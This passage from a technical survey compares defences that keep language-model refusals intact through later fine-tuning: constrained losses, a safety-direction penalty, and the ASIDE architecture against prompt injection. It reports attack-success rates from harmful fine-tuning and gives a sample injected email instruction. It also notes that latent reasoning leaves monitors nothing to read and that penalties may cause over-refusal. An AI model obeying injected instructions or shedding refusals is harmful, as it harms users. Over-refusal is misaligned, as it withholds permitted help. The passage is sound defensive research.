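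| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The constraint had little effect on how well the model learned to write summaries and queries. In mathematics, accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

This constrained loss and the same researchers' recovery examples address the same weakness at different times. A developer trains on recovery examples before releasing a model, but the loss has to be used whenever someone fine-tunes the model later. It can therefore protect a model fine-tuned through a service that applies it, but not one whose weights anyone can download and train with an ordinary loss.

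### Constraining a small set of words

Refusals don't consist only of their first words, and later work has chosen which tokens to protect by their identity rather than their position. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a safe model with its base model on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. For Qwen2.5-7B, these tokens include "I", "cannot" and "provide".

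One experiment tested whether these tokens matter by changing their scores while the base model was writing. Raising the scores cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, and banning the tokens raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens hardly changed attack success.

Their fine-tuning loss adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = ordinary loss + 3 × KL(safe model ‖ model in training), over the 50 tokens only

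The penalty gives more weight to the tokens that safety training changed most. Wang and colleagues tested it on sets of 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful, and also retested the first-token constraint. The table gives attack success on HarmBench.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary loss (%) | First-token constraint (%) | Safety-token penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 7.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 |
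| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 9.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 0.0 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 |

The first-token constraint did much worse here than in the original tests. It also prevented Qwen from learning the mathematics, with accuracy of 56.0%, compared with 81.7% for the ordinary loss and 80.9% for the safety-token penalty. The two studies used different models, numbers of harmful examples and ways of updating the weights, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

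Despite the paper's title, much of the gain came from another part of the method. On the news task, attack success was 73.0% when the penalty applied to changes across the whole vocabulary, 69.0% when it applied only to the safety tokens, and 51.5% when those tokens were weighted by importance. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came when Wang and colleagues mixed into the safe model's predictions the ones it made for the same response with the user's request removed. They did this because, during training on a harmful answer, the safe model is given the answer so far, which makes it less likely to refuse. Recovery examples target the same weakness.

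#### Against adding safe examples

A simpler defence is to add safe examples to the customer's data. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on the news task, adding 500 safe examples to a set that contained 500 harmful ones. Attack success on HarmBench was 84.5%, compared with 1.0% for the penalty. On StrongREJECT, the rates were 15.7% and 2.6%. The model trained with the added examples scored slightly higher on the news task, with 90.8% against 87.8%.

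This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that changing the loss works better than changing the format. The safe examples were ordinary questions and answers from an existing set, and the comparison included no recovery examples, refusal labels or written reasoning. The researchers measured attack success and task accuracy but not over-refusal. A penalty that keeps the probability of "cannot" high could make a model refuse too much, and Llama's HarmBench score after the penalty was better than before any fine-tuning.

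### Penalising a shift inside the network

A penalty can also apply to the model's internal states. Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless reasoning sometimes weakens refusals. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 reasoning examples. A simple classifier could still use the trained models' internal states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. Another classifier, which could predict refusals from the original models' internal states, did no better on the trained models than always guessing the more common outcome. The trained models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this no longer reliably led to a refusal.

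To prevent this, the researchers gave the original model 520 harmful requests, each once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. The average difference between its internal states in the two cases is the safety direction S. If h₀ is the original model's state at some layer and h is the trained model's, the shift along that direction is

d = (h − h₀) · S

and the new loss is

L = ordinary loss + 0.5 × the average of d² over the chosen layers

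A model can still change freely in all other directions. For example, if S points along the first of three coordinates, the penalty for a shift of (0.2, 3, −1) is only 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02.

| Model and training | Harmful responses (%) | Accuracy on science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before fine-tuning | 10.0 | 29.7 |
| 3B, ordinary loss | 20.3 | 28.6 |
| 3B, with the penalty | 10.0 | 25.9 |
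| 7B, before fine-tuning | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| 7B, ordinary loss | 25.3 | 35.7 |
| 7B, with the penalty | 11.3 | 31.3 |

The penalty undid the damage to safety but somewhat lowered scores on science questions. Scores on competition mathematics were mixed, and each test had only 30 problems. The first attempt on the smaller model, which penalised seven layers, failed. It removed the shift in those layers, but the shift persisted in later ones, so the researchers had to extend the penalty to 14 layers.

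In the larger model, the penalty worked partly by changing the format of the responses. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model to write long chains of thought, and the harmful responses were concentrated among those that contained them. With the penalty, the model wrote them less often. Changing the loss can therefore also change the format of a model's responses, and some of the safety gain may come from that.

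Zhu and colleagues found the original problem in only these two models. By their definition, it didn't appear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in models from two other families, or in the 3B model when they trained it on a different mathematics set. They also didn't compare the penalty with other defences under matched conditions.

### How a longer target changes the loss

Adding reasoning to a target reduces the answer's share of the loss. If a target has 300 tokens of reasoning and a 10-token answer, the answer supplies 10 of the 310 terms, or about 3%. The developer would have to multiply the answer's terms by 30 to give the answer half the total weight.

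The answer's share of the actual loss may be smaller still. If the reasoning tokens have an average loss of 0.5 each and the answer tokens 0.1, the answer contributes 1 out of 151, or 0.7%. A low loss means the model already gives the right answer once it has the reasoning, so this small share isn't necessarily a problem. After "I should decline", for example, the model has little left to learn about refusing. Extra weight on the answer should matter most when the model reasons well but still answers badly.

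Longer targets also change the balance between examples. If a batch contains this 310-token target and a 10-token bare refusal, and the software averages the loss over all tokens, the bare refusal gets 3% of the weight. If the software averages within each example first, the bare refusal gets half. Two developers with the same data could therefore train quite different models.

In Shi and colleagues' method, the second round of training counts only the answer. They tested four ways of training on mathematics and general questions, using a score that weights accuracy at 70% and correct use of the expected format at 30%, averaged over four datasets.

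| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.767 | 0.759 |
| All tokens, with markers around the reasoning and the answer | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Answer tokens only, with markers | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| All tokens, then answer tokens only, with markers | 0.844 | 0.805 |

Training only on the answers usually improved accuracy, but the models often failed to produce the format because the loss didn't train them to write it. On one mathematics set, Qwen3-8B used the format correctly 59% of the time, compared with nearly 100% when the loss included all tokens. Training in two rounds avoided this problem. However, none of the four conditions used the ordinary loss in a second round, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

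The markers alone are almost purely a change of format, since they add no facts or reasoning. Average accuracy rose in two of five models and fell in three. None of these tests involved refusals, so we don't yet know whether extra weight on the decision would make safety reasoning more reliable.

### Building the distinction into the network

Developers can build into the architecture some of the information they normally put in the format. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains the sentence "Forward all messages to this address." The assistant should treat the sentence as data, not as an instruction. Attacks that exploit confusion between the two are called prompt injection. Developers usually mark the boundary with special tokens or a written warning, but the words inside the email still enter the network in the same form as a real instruction would.

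*ASIDE* (2025) describes a network that represents the same word differently in instructions and in data. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original. "Forward" in the email therefore differs from "forward" in a user's request from the first layer onwards, however far it is from the nearest boundary marker. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters.

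Several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models modified with ASIDE separated instructions from data much better than the same models with an unchanged architecture, and they were about as useful on ordinary tasks. Prompt injection also succeeded less often, without any safety training or defensive prompt, so the improvement is unlikely to come from safety content in the training data. The tests covered only single exchanges, where it is clear which text is data. This can be less clear in a longer conversation, where a user might paste in a document and later ask the assistant to follow the instructions in it.

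ASIDE can't replace training on refusals. The request to track the daughter's phone is a genuine instruction from the user, so even separating instructions from data perfectly would give the model no reason to decline.

#### Reasoning without words

An architecture can also remove the written reasoning. The model could take its own internal state as the next input instead of a sampled token, which would preserve information that a single token loses.

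Finding a target for the intermediate steps is difficult. Kim and Suzuki's parity network failed when the loss covered only its final answer, but for parity a program can compute the missing intermediate results. In the phone example, a developer can write "She is 19, so an adult" but has no direct way to write the internal state that should represent it. The parity result comes from a one-layer network, so it is weak evidence about large models, which might learn useful internal steps from the answers alone or from written reasoning that developers gradually remove.

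Such a model would also leave nothing for a person or a monitor to read, so improving refusals like this would remove one of the main ways to check why it refused.

### Cost, access, durability and inspection

The choice between these methods often depends on what a developer is able to change. The table compares them on practical grounds.

| Change | Main cost | Access needed | Under later fine-tuning | Ease of inspection |
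|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in fine-tuning | Writing the examples; longer responses if they contain reasoning | Any fine-tuning service that accepts the data | Can fade quickly | People can read the examples |
| Labels or comments in pretraining | Scoring a huge body of text and training from scratch | The whole pretraining process | More durable in tests, though other data changed too | People can read the labels, and software can read their probabilities |
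| Loss | Extra computation and memory | The training code and usually the original model | Strong protection, but only while the special loss is in use | The formula is readable; its effects appear only in tests |
| Architecture | New training and serving software | The weights and the code that runs them | The structure stays, but the model's use of it may change | Depends on the design; internal reasoning is hard to read |

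Training with the safety-token penalty took 1.6 times as long as with the ordinary loss and used 1.8 times as much memory, mainly because the original model has to run alongside the one being trained. These extra resources are needed only during fine-tuning, whereas written reasoning takes extra compute every time the model responds. For a heavily used model, a loss that makes training more demanding could therefore easily use less compute overall.

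Durability is harder to compare because researchers have tested the methods against different kinds of later training. Recovery examples can lose much of their effect after fifty updates on harmless instructions. The first-token constraint and the safety-token penalty withstood deliberately harmful data, but in those tests the defender controlled the loss. Defenders have no such control over openly released models, so a fairer comparison for those models would test recovery examples against pretraining labels after the same fine-tuning with an ordinary loss.

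Changes to the training examples are the easiest of these for an outsider to check. A reader who disagrees with the reasons for declining to track the daughter can point to the sentence they think is wrong. A safety direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and a developer can only find out whether it also captures something unwanted, such as a tendency to refuse anything that mentions a phone, by testing the model. But readable examples can still lead to unpredictable behaviour, as with the models that learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?", so a developer who changes only the format still needs those tests.
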